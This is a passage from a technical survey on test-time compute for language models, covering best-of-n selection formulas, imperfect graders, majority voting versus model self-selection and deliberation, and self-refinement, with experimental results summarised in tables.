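whatever the prompt or the grader. For n = 8 that is about 18 nats. Training can aim for this number directly, and their full method, BoNBoN, combines this objective with the simple one. On a dialogue task with n = 8, the trained model achieved high win rates from single samples while changing the average length of responses very little.

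Reinforcement learning can have a similar result. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) considers training that rewards an answer for passing a grader's cut-off and penalises divergence from the base model's distribution. As the weight of the penalty approaches zero, the ideal trained model's answers have the same distribution as answers found by sampling from the base model until one passes.

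This kind of training turns the direct part of best-of-n into amortised optimisation. If the training worked perfectly, someone who saw only the answers could not tell whether a program had compared eight candidates or the model had produced just one. Good answers alone are therefore not evidence that a search took place when the model answered.

### Grades that only partly track quality

The formulas so far describe the highest-graded answer, which may not be the best one. A simple way to include errors in the grades is to assume that grades and true quality follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r. Measure both in standard deviations from the model's average. Answers with a grade of g then have an average quality of r × g, so

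expected gain in quality = r × expected maximum of n normal draws.

The expected maximum is 1.54 standard deviations for ten draws and 2.51 for a hundred. A grader with r = 0.5 halves these gains to 0.77 and 1.25. A hundred samples with this grader therefore give a smaller gain than ten with a perfect one, and nearly six hundred would be needed to match it. The gain rises slowly with extra samples because, for large n, the maximum grows only about as fast as √(2 ln n).

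In this model, more samples always help if grade and quality are positively correlated, because the model assumes that the relation between them is the same at extreme grades as at ordinary ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) drops this assumption and gives correct and wrong answers separate normal distributions of grades. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest-graded answer is correct. The average grade of each group matters most when there are few samples, but the spreads decide the outcome when there are many, because the group with the wider spread produces the more extreme grades.

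If correct answers have the higher average but wrong answers have the wider spread, accuracy rises at first and eventually falls towards zero. The highest wrong grade catches up with the highest correct one at roughly

n = exp[(difference in averages)² ÷ (2 × (difference in spreads)²)].

Suppose the averages differ by 1 and the correct answers have a standard deviation of 1. This crossover comes at about 7 samples if the wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, but at about 3,000 if theirs is 1.25. The estimate is rough, and Yano and colleagues do not offer it as the best number of samples to draw. But it shows that a modest difference in the spread of grades can determine whether the kind of over-optimisation that experiments have observed under strong selection begins almost at once or hardly ever matters.

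### Graders that pass or fail

Some graders only accept or reject. Let p be the chance that a sample is correct, t the rate at which correct answers pass, and f the rate at which wrong ones pass. If a program returns an answer that has passed, the chance that it is correct is

pt ÷ (pt + (1 − p)f).

Suppose 10% of samples are correct (p = 0.1), and the grader passes 90% of correct answers (t = 0.9) and 10% of wrong ones (f = 0.1). Out of 1,000 samples, 90 of the 100 correct answers pass, and so do 90 of the 900 wrong ones. An accepted answer is therefore correct half the time. Drawing more samples can't change this, because they add correct and wrong accepted answers in the same proportion. The grader can raise the odds of being correct only once, by a factor of t/f, which here takes them from 1:9 to 1:1.

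More samples help only by raising the chance that at least one answer is accepted. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows that if a program picks at random among the accepted answers, and counts as failing when there are none, its accuracy is the limit above multiplied by that chance. In the example, accuracy is 9% with one sample and 43% with ten, and it never exceeds 50%. Coverage is 65% at ten samples and practically 100% at a hundred, so the selection gap widens from 22 percentage points to 50.

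Reducing f is usually the best way to raise the limit. Lowering f from 0.1 to 0.01 would raise the limit from 50% to 91%, whereas passing every correct answer would raise it only to 53%.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, make this argument about programs that pass incomplete unit tests. They conclude that if a strong model's single attempt is correct more often than a weak model's accepted programs are, the weak model can't match that accuracy, however many samples it draws.

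Their mathematical model adds tasks of different difficulty. Using figures for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, they assume that 58% of tasks are easy and 42% are hard. Llama solves an easy task 87% of the time and a hard one 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. By the formula above, an accepted program is correct 96% of the time on an easy task and 37% of the time on a hard one. After one rejection, the chance that the task is easy drops from 58% to 17%. Later acceptances are therefore less trustworthy, even though the tests haven't changed. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best policy under these figures is to stop after two attempts.

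Dorner and colleagues extend the result to graders that give numerical grades. Any cut-off turns these grades into pass or fail, with its own values of t and f. Plotting t against f for every cut-off produces the grader's ROC curve. Few answers of either kind pass a strict cut-off, so its point on the curve is near the origin. As n grows, best-of-n increasingly behaves like a very strict cut-off. If the curve starts at the origin, the limit on accuracy is the same formula with t/f replaced by the curve's slope at the origin. Sampling until an answer passes a cut-off leads to the same limit as the cut-off becomes stricter.

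At n = 2, the improvement depends instead on the area A under the whole curve, which is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher grade than a wrong one. The gain in accuracy over a single sample is p(1 − p)(2A − 1), so a model that is right 10% of the time improves to about 17% if A = 0.9. Two graders can have the same area but different slopes at the origin, so accuracy with a few samples does not determine accuracy with many. Dorner and colleagues observed this on one school-level mathematics question, where different graders gave almost identical results for up to three samples and then diverged. They also prove that accuracy can decline with n only if the ROC curve is not concave throughout, meaning that a stricter cut-off sometimes makes accepted answers less reliable. Yano and colleagues' wide spread of grades for wrong answers produces this kind of curve.

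Iyengar shows that asking the same grader several times and taking a majority vote lowers the limit on accuracy whenever it increases wrong acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones. Suppose 15% of wrong answers are deceptive and pass two times in three, while the others never pass. A single check accepts 10% of wrong answers, but a vote over many checks accepts nearly all the deceptive ones, or about 15% of all wrong answers. Even if voting raised t from 0.9 to 1, the limit in the earlier example would fall from 50% to 43%. The assumption is realistic, since Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight language-model graders.

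### What the model can already produce

Even a perfect grader needs a correct candidate to choose. If each sample has a chance p of being correct, the chance that at least one of n is correct is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A 1% chance per sample gives 9.6% with ten samples and 63% with a hundred, and reaching 95% takes about three hundred. If the chance per sample is 0.01%, a hundred samples give only 1%. Brown and colleagues found problems that the model solved correctly in 1% of samples or fewer.

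Such problems also require a much better grader. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, accuracy on a problem where each sample has a 1% chance of being correct can never exceed 8.3%, although a hundred samples would include a correct answer 63% of the time.

The coverage formula applies to one problem at a time, so putting an average success rate into it gives misleading results. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved competition-style mathematics problems 27% of the time on average, which would imply 96% coverage at ten attempts if every problem were equally hard. Coverage calculated from the success rates on individual problems was only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

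### When the candidates share one context

Most of these results assume independent samples. But when a model lists the café names in one context, each name depends on the earlier ones and so comes from a different distribution.

The win rate of n/(n + 1), about 91% for ten candidates, fails first. If all ten candidates are versions of one idea, choosing among them is barely better than taking a single sample, and the win rate stays near 50%. If the model uses its early attempts to improve the later ones, the win rate could exceed 91%.

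The KL formula is no longer even an upper bound, because a candidate can become more than n times as probable as it would be in response to a direct request. For example, a name the model would hardly ever suggest first may be quite likely in eighth place, once the obvious names are listed. The near-optimality result no longer applies either, because it covers only reweighting a fixed base distribution.

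The coverage formula can give too high or too low a figure when candidates aren't independent. Suppose each of ten candidates has a 10% chance of being correct. Coverage is 65% if they are independent, 10% if they are all correct or all wrong together, and 100% if the model spreads them so that exactly one is always correct. Spreading them out helps much less when each has only a 1% chance, because ten such chances add up to at most 10%, and independent samples already give 9.6%. Coverage could exceed 10% on such a problem only if earlier candidates raised the later ones' chances of being correct.

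Similarity between candidates also reduces the gain in the normal model. If the qualities of any two candidates have a correlation of 0.5, the expected quality of the best of ten falls from 1.54 to about 1.09 standard deviations above the mean, even with a perfect grader.

The formulas for imperfect graders require both the answers and the verdicts to be independent. When all the grading happens in one context, the network reads its earlier ratings before writing the next one, so a mistaken 9 for the first name may influence the other nine ratings. Rates t and f measured in separate grading calls may therefore not apply. The recommendation also need not follow the ratings, which makes the choice more like soft best-of-n, except that no known formula relates the ratings to each name's chance of being recommended.

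Iyengar writes the chance of success as the chance that the list contains a correct candidate (coverage) multiplied by the chance of selecting a correct one if it does. This holds however the list is produced, even if the candidates are not independent, provided the model recommends one of them. If the model instead writes a new answer after reading its list, its accuracy can exceed coverage.

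## Experiments on sampling several answers and choosing one

The best-of-n formulas depend on how often a batch of samples contains a good answer and how well a grader recognises it, and experiments have to measure both. Experiments can also test whether grading is worth doing. Majority voting needs no grader, so where a program can count matching answers, a grader must do better than voting, not only better than a single sample.

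A grader can pick correct answers more often than chance and still do worse than a vote among the samples. Suppose a model answers 50% of problems correctly with one sample, and at least one of eight samples is correct on 80% of them. If the grader's picks are correct on 58% of problems and the vote is correct on 62%, the grader improves on a single sample, but the program would be more accurate if it used the vote instead.

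Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced self-consistency, which samples several answers and chooses the most common, in 2022. Researchers also proposed many methods in which a model plans, criticises its own work or debates with copies of itself, often reporting improvements over a single answer. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, objects that nearly all these methods make the model write far more text, which raises accuracy by itself. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) had already compared such methods under a shared limit of 20 queries or 10,000 tokens, and found that self-consistency often won. But it used only 100 questions from each dataset and gave no confidence intervals, so chance could explain many of the differences.

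Also in 2024, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues found that as they drew more samples, coverage on word problems (the share with at least one correct sample) rose further above the share solved by majority vote. This suggested that a better grader could find many correct answers that voting misses. The hope that a model could be that grader rests on the generation-verification gap, the idea that judging an answer is easier than producing it. Song and colleagues were among those who used this gap to improve models on tasks with checkable answers.

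### How much a vote leaves behind

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HEAVYSKILL*, measured coverage and voting on the same samples, using small open models and leading commercial models from 2025. On BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition-style mathematics problems, a single answer from GPT-5 Thinking was correct about 70% of the time. With eight samples, coverage was 86% and the vote was correct on 67% of problems. With sixteen, the figures were 91% and 73%. The selection gap was therefore 19 percentage points with eight samples and 18 with sixteen.

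Coverage can overstate how often the samples include a correct answer that a grader could recognise, especially in multiple-choice tests. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model, averaged 49% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. With sixteen samples per question, its coverage was 90% and voting scored 51%, a gap of 39 points. But sixteen random guesses would include the right option at least once on 99% of questions. Many of the model's correct answers were probably lucky guesses too, with no sound reasoning for a grader to find.

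Programming problems don't have this weakness, because a program that passes thorough tests is unlikely to be a lucky guess. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B solved 70% on average with one sample, and its coverage was 89%. Voting on the text of the programs would be useless, since correct programs are rarely identical.

### The model's pick against the vote

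Mirzaei's experiment isolates the effect of choosing among sampled answers. It used three instruction-following models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each model answered 150 questions from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, and 150 from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. All methods were tested on the same questions without access to the correct answers, and a program extracted and marked the final answers.

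Mirzaei tested seven methods on the two smaller models and four on the largest. To make the comparison fair, Mirzaei matched each method against voting with the same total number of generated tokens, including those in critiques and verdicts. Measuring voting's accuracy at different token counts began with the model generating sixteen independent solutions to each question at a temperature of 0.7. A program then drew random subsets of one to sixteen solutions, 200 times for each size, and recorded each subset's winning answer and token count. When a method's token count fell between those of two subset sizes, the analysis used linear interpolation to estimate voting's accuracy.

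For example, when the 1.5-billion-parameter model chose among eight of its own samples on GSM8K, it used 2,369 tokens per question and scored 71.3%. Voting with the same token budget scored 79.1%. To see how much such differences depended on the particular questions, Mirzaei recalculated them on 10,000 random resamples of the 150 questions. Mirzaei also applied a stricter significance threshold within each combination of model and benchmark, because when many comparisons are made, some will look significant by chance.

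No method reliably beat voting in any of the 36 comparisons. In ten of them, a method did reliably worse than voting, and in all ten the model either chose among its own answers or criticised and rewrote them. Only two of the ten remain significant after correcting for all 36 comparisons.

Differences between the samples could still explain such results, so the most informative test compares two ways of choosing from the same samples. The model generated eight solutions, received all eight in one prompt, and had to reply with the number of the one most likely to be correct. Separately, a program found the most common answer among the same eight.

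| Model and benchmark | One sample (%) | Model's pick of eight (%) | Vote over the same eight (%) | Advantage of the vote in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 70.1 | 71.3 | 79.3 | 8.0 (3.3 to 13.3) |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 44.1 | 46.7 | 58.0 | 11.3 (6.0 to 17.3) |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.4 | 84.0 | 89.3 | 5.3 (0.7 to 10.7) |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 55.7 | 52.0 | 69.3 | 17.3 (11.3 to 24.0) |
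| 7B, GSM8K | 90.1 | 90.7 | 92.7 | 2.0 (−0.7 to 5.3) |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 67.9 | 71.3 | 72.7 | 1.3 (−2.0 to 4.7) |

Voting does clearly better with the two smaller models. At 7 billion parameters, its advantage is too small to distinguish from zero with 150 questions. The largest gap is at 3 billion parameters on MATH-500, so the advantage does not shrink steadily as model size increases.

The one-sample column comes from the separate pool of sixteen, so it is only roughly comparable with the others. Even so, the smaller models seem to have been barely able to recognise correct solutions, because their picks scored within four points of a single sample. One reason is that the smallest model chose the first solution about three-quarters of the time, and always choosing the first of eight independent samples is no better on average than drawing only one.

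The model's pick and the vote can score differently only on questions where they give different answers and one of them is correct. Mirzaei's percentages imply that on GSM8K the pick was correct on 2 of 16 such questions for the smallest model, 3 of 14 for the middle one and 1 of 5 for the largest. For MATH-500, the same percentages give 2 of 21, 1 of 28 and 2 of 6, in the same order.

Mirzaei concludes that the gap closes because larger models agree with the vote more often, while remaining poor judges when they disagree with it. Agreement did rise a great deal, with the smallest model departing from the vote on 55 of the 150 MATH-500 questions and the largest on only 24. But for the largest model, the claim about judgement rests on eleven questions, of which it got three right. A grader that is right half the time on such questions would match the vote, and it could easily get only three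 of eleven right by chance.

Other features of the experiment limit the conclusion. Solutions were cut off at 1,024 tokens, so some never reached an answer, which affects voting less than methods that depend on one solution. For the largest model on MATH-500, the model's pick scored 2.4 points below voting with equal compute. On the 109 questions where every method and every baseline sample produced a readable answer, it scored 2.7 points above voting. This subset leaves out the longer and harder problems, so neither figure is obviously the right one. The experiment ran each randomised method only once and used only one wording of the request to choose.

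An early version of the analysis also mistakenly ignored the model's choice and scored best-of-8 as a vote, so best-of-8 looked as good as voting. Mirzaei noticed the error when the two sets of figures matched to the decimal place, corrected it, and released the generations so that others could check the results.

### Deliberating over the samples

Experiments by Wang, Guo and colleagues suggest the opposite for several of the strongest models they tested. Their procedure, which they call heavy thinking, starts with eight or sixteen independent solutions. A program shortens and shuffles these, then puts them into one prompt. In that prompt, the researchers instruct the model to evaluate each solution critically, not to follow the majority automatically, and to work out the answer again if all the solutions seem wrong. The model then writes a final answer. The researchers repeated this last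 step four times and averaged the accuracy.

HMMT, in the table below, is another mathematics competition.

| Model, samples and benchmark | Average sample (%) | Coverage (%) | Vote (%) | After deliberation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking, 16, BeyondAIME | 70.1 | 91.0 | 73.0 | 82.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, 8, BeyondAIME | 83.1 | 96.0 | 83.0 | 92.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Thinking, 16, BeyondAIME | 59.4 | 83.4 | 70.0 | 68.3 |
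| Claude 4.5 Thinking, 16, HMMT | 69.4 | 86.7 | 80.0 | 85.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, 8, HMMT | 78.3 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, 8, HMMT | 58.8 | 83.3 | 73.3 | 60.8 |

Deliberation removed more than half of GPT-5's selection gap on BeyondAIME and most of Gemini's. Extra computation alone doesn't seem to explain this, because GPT-5 scored 79.5% when it deliberated over eight samples and 73% when the answer was chosen by a vote over sixteen. But voting beat deliberation for Claude on BeyondAIME, and the open models Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B scored considerably lower on HMMT with deliberation than with voting. HMMT has only 30 problems, so one problem changes a vote's score by 3.3 percentage points.

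GPT-5's vote over eight samples on BeyondAIME was less accurate (67.0%) than its average sample (69.9%). This can happen if wrong answers often coincide, but it is surprising here because competition problems allow so many different wrong answers. Perhaps the program sometimes failed to recognise that two differently written answers were the same. This is a guess, but if it is right, the comparison makes deliberation look better than it should.

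Wang and colleagues tested whether deliberation could recover correct answers that were in the minority. They had R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answer each of 10,000 mathematics questions sixteen times. Among questions where fewer than half of the samples were correct, deliberation corrected over 500 and left about 1,400 unsolved. Where more than half were correct, it succeeded over 98% of the time and made the result worse on about 30 questions.

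These results show that the model wasn't just following the majority, but they don't directly measure its advantage over voting. A correct answer can win the vote without a majority, as 111 did in the earlier sum with three votes out of eight. The model may also write a new answer, so some of the rescues may be new solutions rather than successful choices. In the paper's main results on mathematics and science, the share of problems where at least one of the four deliberated answers was correct exceeded the coverage of the original samples for only one combination of model, benchmark and sample size, although the paper claims that deliberation often finds correct answers missing from the samples. The gains over voting could therefore come mostly from recognising correct answers already in the samples.

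Recognising correct answers doesn't seem to require the ability to find them. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solves only 12.8% of the competition problems in AIME25, fewer than R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Yet when the larger model deliberated over the smaller one's samples, the results were better than the smaller model's average sample. This fits the idea that judging can be easier than generating, though the larger model may also have benefited from being better at following instructions.

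### When no two answers match

Stories, like café names, give a vote nothing to count, so a grader only has to improve on one sample.

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, define the generation-verification gap as

gap = average quality of the answer the model selects from N samples − average quality of one sample.

One experiment had Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters choose among their own short stories. Each model wrote N stories for a prompt, compared every possible pair (28 comparisons for eight stories), and chose the story that won most often. GPT-5.2, a stronger model, then judged the chosen stories against a baseline of single samples.

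The chosen stories won more than half of these comparisons from N = 2 onwards. Their win rate rose with N and was higher for the larger model at every N. So the models' choices were informative on a task where they had only their own judgement to choose by. But GPT-5.2 judged which stories were better. If it and the choosing model both favour elaborate metaphors, for example, the win rate would rise without readers liking the stories any more.

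Motwani and colleagues provide indirect evidence about human readers. They trained the 4-billion-parameter model further on its own comparisons, which it made using a gradually lengthening list of criteria. People preferred the trained model's stories to the original's 70.5% of the time, so the model's judgements must have partly matched human taste. However, this result measures the effect of the whole training method, not of a single choice among samples.

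Deliberation was less successful on open-ended requests. On Arena-Hard, a set of chat requests where a model judges the replies, all five models that Wang and colleagues tested scored slightly lower after deliberating than with an average sample, by 0.1 to 2.1 points. This may be because combining several replies produces something blander than the best of them, whereas Motwani and colleagues' procedure returned one story unchanged. Nobody has tested that explanation on these tasks.

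Results on programming were also disappointing, given how far coverage exceeded the average sample's score. On LiveCodeBench, that gap was 19 points for GPT-OSS-20B, but deliberation scored 69.2%, slightly below the average sample's 69.7%. Kimi K2 Thinking, a larger open model, improved from 81.2% to 83.7%, with coverage of 91%. Reading a program and deciding whether it works is evidently hard for these models, and running it on test cases would be a more direct check.

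### Does the model know when it is right?

A program can also ask a model to check a single answer, without showing it any alternatives. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) tested whether this check adds anything beyond the probabilities the model already gives its answers.

The test used multiple-choice questions. The program scored each option by the sum of its tokens' log probabilities and, separately, by that sum divided by the number of tokens. An option of three tokens with probabilities of 0.5 each has a sum of −2.08 and an average of −0.69. Using the average stops long options from losing merely because they contain more tokens. The program converted the scores into probabilities across the options and used the winning option's probability as the model's confidence. For self-verification, the program gave the same model the option with the best average score,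 asked whether it was correct, and calculated the confidence from the relative probabilities of "True" and "False".

The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. ARC-Challenge contains difficult school science questions, and TruthfulQA targets common misconceptions.

| Model | ARC: average score | ARC: self-verification | ARC: total score | TruthfulQA: average score | TruthfulQA: self-verification | TruthfulQA: total score |
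|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Phi-2 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

On the science questions, self-verification helped the Qwen models and Phi-2 a great deal. When Qwen-7B answered only the half of the questions it was most confident about, its error rate was 12% with self-verification as the measure of confidence and 36% with the average score. On TruthfulQA, the total score was better than self-verification for every model, and it needs no second request. TinyLlama was more likely to endorse its wrong answers than its right ones. Rewording the request so that Qwen-1.5B audited its answer instead of just judging it raised its figure on TruthfulQA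 from 0.55 to 0.62.

Phalod suggests that a model may detect weak reasoning but miss a fluent falsehood. This is plausible, because a misconception the model has learned may affect both its answers and its checks. But the two benchmarks also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

These figures can't be used directly in the earlier formula for choosing between two samples, which depends on how well the grader separates right and wrong answers to the same question. Suppose a grader gives 0.9 to every answer to an easy question and 0.2 to every answer to a hard one. It will rank correct answers above wrong ones quite well across the whole test, because more of the answers to easy questions are correct. But it gives all eight samples for any one question the same grade, so it can't help choose among them.

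*Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) reports results on choosing among answers with Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, which are newer than the commercial models in the deliberation experiments. A controller assigns tasks to other calls of the same model over many rounds, stores the results and then submits one of them. Like Iyengar, the researchers separate coverage from the chance of choosing a correct answer when one exists.

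They also compare the submitted answer with a random pick from the candidates at the end of the longest chains of work. If one of three candidates is correct, a random pick succeeds a third of the time, so submitting the correct answer counts as a gain of 67 percentage points. They average the gain over only the runs that produced at least one correct answer.

With GPT-5.5 on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles made of coloured grids, the average gain over a random pick was 11 points. A simpler controller, which decided each step in one call, gained 3. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on LongCoT-mini, a set of long reasoning problems, the simpler controller was slightly ahead. A positive gain means that the system chose better than chance, but Dahal and colleagues did not compare the system with a vote. The system could also submit an answer from outside the group used for the random pick, so the gain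 doesn't isolate one decision as Mirzaei's test does.

They also found that a model can judge answers better in a separate review than at the end of the call that wrote them. Calls that wrote mathematical proofs with Gemini 3.1 Pro ended by rating their own confidence. These ratings separated correct from incorrect proofs hardly better than guessing, scoring 0.55 on the scale used in the table above. The controller, running on the same model, scored 0.88 when it reviewed the finished proofs. The difference was smaller for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Inaccurate ratings from the call that wrote an answer therefore don't show that the model can't judge it.

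### Training a model to verify

Practice at solving problems does not reliably make a model better at judging solutions. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the Qwen2.5 models on the same mathematics problems. They rewarded one copy for correct answers and the other only for correctly judging whether its own answers were right. The second copy's batches contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so it couldn't succeed by judging every answer right.

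Both copies then judged solutions from another model. The table shows how often they were correct.

| Model size | Before this training (%) | Trained to solve (%) | Trained to verify (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3B | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7B | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Training to verify made a large difference to the smallest model, but for the largest it was less than one point better than training to solve. Untrained accuracy also rose with size, which may partly explain why Mirzaei's largest model caught up with the vote.

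Chen and colleagues then had the smallest model sample several solutions and check each one, and used both the vote and the checks to choose the final answer. When the model was trained to verify, adding the checks raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 55.2% to 56.4%, and on OlympiadBench, a harder set, from 25.8% to 27.2%. It made no difference on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions. On AIME25 accuracy rose from 3.3% to 6.7%, but this is only one extra problem out of 30. When the model was trained to solve, the checks lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 1.2 points and on Minerva by 2.2.

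So training can make the model's verdicts slightly helpful instead of slightly harmful, at least at this size. The trained judge was much better than the untrained one, but not much better than the vote. Mirzaei cites a stronger result by Zhang and colleagues (2025), who found that a model of about 7 billion parameters could beat majority voting once trained to verify its answers. Mirzaei concludes that such a verifier is useful because of its training.

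Training a model to verify answers also changed the answers it generated. The 1.5-billion-parameter model trained only to judge solved an average of 21.7% of problems across six benchmarks, compared with 20.2% for the one trained to solve. At 7 billion parameters the two were nearly level, but the model trained to judge used about a quarter as many tokens. An improvement in best-of-n after this training could therefore come from better candidates as well as better choices. The way to separate the two effects is to compare the model's pick with a vote over the same samples.

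A model's unaided verdicts can also be good enough to train on. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) used puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. They had a model judge each of its own solutions several times, then trained it only on solutions on which the verdicts largely agreed. One round of this raised the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, from 31.0% to 40.7%. Using the true solutions to judge instead raised it to 46.6%, so the model's own judgement produced more than half the gain of an outside check. A version with 1 billion parameters improved by only 0.6 points.

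### Why the experiments disagree

Model size explains part of the pattern. Within the Qwen family, larger models judged better in experiments by Mirzaei, Phalod, Chen and colleagues, and Motwani and colleagues. But size alone does not ensure good judgement. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B verified its answers poorly in Phalod's test despite being slightly larger than Qwen-7B, and Qwen3-32B was less accurate with deliberation than with voting on HMMT with eight samples.

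The way a model makes its choice may matter as much. Mirzaei's models had to reply with just a number after reading eight solutions. On GSM8K, the smallest model used about 2,370 tokens to generate eight solutions and choose one, the same as for generating eight solutions alone, so it had almost no room to check a calculation before choosing. The models in the deliberation experiments could write out their analysis, and Motwani and colleagues' models compared only two stories at a time. Mirzaei's models might have judged better in a different format, but this is conjecture, because none of these experiments changed the format while keeping both the model and the samples fixed. Mirzaei accepts that a more structured request, or separate grades for each solution, might do better.

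How well voting and judging by the model work depends on the task. When a misconception leads to the same wrong answer in many samples, voting fails, and the model is likely to make the same mistake when judging. Judging is probably easiest when the quality of an answer is apparent from reading it, as it may be with a story, and hardest when checking an answer means solving the problem again.

A grader can beat the vote only if it corrects the vote's wrong answers more often than it replaces correct answers with wrong ones. Mirzaei's small models fell far short of this. GPT-5 must have achieved it on BeyondAIME, because its deliberated answers were 9.5 points more accurate than the vote over the same sixteen samples. If the vote was counted properly, a strong model that can reason at length can get more from its samples than counting does, although part of that advantage may come from solving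 the problem again.

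## Experiments on criticising and rewriting an answer

Self-refinement revises a single answer instead of choosing among several. The model writes a draft, and the program sends the draft back to the model with a request to point out errors. The program then sends both the draft and the criticism and asks for an improved version. This version replaces the draft, and the cycle repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until the model finds no errors. Three rounds take seven model calls, one for the draft and two for each round.

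The procedure resembles hill climbing, a search method that starts from one candidate, makes a small change, scores both versions and keeps the change only if the score went up. Someone adjusting a radio aerial does this by turning it slightly, listening, and turning it back if the reception got worse. The score never falls, but the search can stop at a position where every small turn makes reception worse, even though a much better position lies further round.

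Self-refinement can choose its changes better than a basic hill climber, which tries them blindly, because the criticism may identify the faulty step. But the usual version doesn't compare the new answer with the old one. The model revises its answer to follow the criticism, and the next round starts from the revision even if it is worse.

### Which draft the procedure returns

Self-refinement involves selection only if earlier drafts remain candidates for the final answer. Madaan and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Self-Refine* and tested it on seven tasks, including dialogue, program optimisation and school mathematics. Their general algorithm returns the newest draft, so on most tasks there is no selection among drafts. The exception is inventing acronyms, where a rewrite can make an acronym easier to pronounce but less relevant. For this task, the model scores each draft on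 several aspects, and the scores determine which one is returned. The method then generates, grades and selects, although the candidates depend on one another.

The stopping rule can also select the answer. If the loop can end when the criticism approves a draft, the procedure returns the first draft that passes, which is generate-and-test with one candidate at a time. Reflexion (Shinn and colleagues, 2023) works this way. The model judges whether its own answer is correct. If it decides the answer is wrong, it writes a short reflection on what might have gone wrong and tries again with its reflections in its context.

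*Confidence-Guided Self-Refinement* (Jin, Tanno and colleagues, 2026) uses a small trained network as the judge. It decides whether to stop, recheck the reasoning or try a different approach, based on how sharply peaked the model's token probabilities were over the course of an answer. When the network was confident about stopping, the answer was right 92.6% of the time, compared with about 70% of the answers in its training data. The loop took 2.7 steps on average, and Jin and colleagues report that it used about 190 times fewer tokens than a vote over 512 samples. Each extra vote adds less than the one before, so a vote over three samples would be a harder baseline to beat. If the loop reaches its limit without stopping, it returns the last answer, even if an earlier one was better.

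### Repairs and breakages

A simple model shows what happens when nothing compares the drafts. Let p be the share of answers that are right before a round. Suppose the rewrite repairs a fraction c of the wrong answers and breaks a fraction r of the right ones. Accuracy after the round is

p(1 − r) + (1 − p)c.

With p = 0.70, c = 0.15 and r = 0.05, the right answers that survive contribute 0.665 and the repaired ones 0.045, so accuracy rises to 0.71. If the rates stay the same, repeated rounds bring it towards

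c ÷ (c + r) = 0.75,

where repairs and breakages cancel out. Each round covers a fifth of the remaining distance (c + r = 0.20), so accuracy is still only about 0.73 after five rounds.

The limit doesn't depend on the starting accuracy. A model that begins at 0.90 with the same two rates falls to 0.87 after one round, then drifts towards 0.75. A round helps only if c/r is greater than p/(1 − p), which is 2.3 at an accuracy of 0.70 and 9 at 0.90. A stronger model has fewer wrong answers to repair and more right ones to lose, so it needs a much higher c/r to benefit from rewriting.

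If a grader compares the old and new drafts, as in hill climbing, and accepts 90% of the repairs but only 20% of the breakages, the effective repair and breakage rates become 0.135 and 0.01. One round then raises accuracy from 0.70 to about 0.73, and the limit rises to 0.93. A grader that never accepted a breakage would let accuracy approach 100%, as long as it kept accepting some repairs. Even a fairly poor grader helps, provided the rewrites don't come to exploit its weaknesses.

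Assuming constant rates is generous, because the model probably corrects the easy mistakes first, which lowers c in later rounds. Many rewrites also change nothing.

### The early claims and the objections to them

Madaan and colleagues reported in 2023 that Self-Refine improved results by about 20 percentage points on average over the seven tasks, based on human judgements and automatic measures. But the gain on school mathematics was at most 0.2 points.

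Huang and colleagues (2023) then tested what they called intrinsic self-correction in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. In this setup, the model gets no outside information about whether its answer is right. According to Mirzaei's summary, asking for a correction this way often lowered accuracy. Many of the gains reported by others came from using the correct answer to decide when to stop. A survey by Kamoi and colleagues (2024) likewise found that reported gains often relied on conditions that rarely hold in practice, such as reliable outside feedback.

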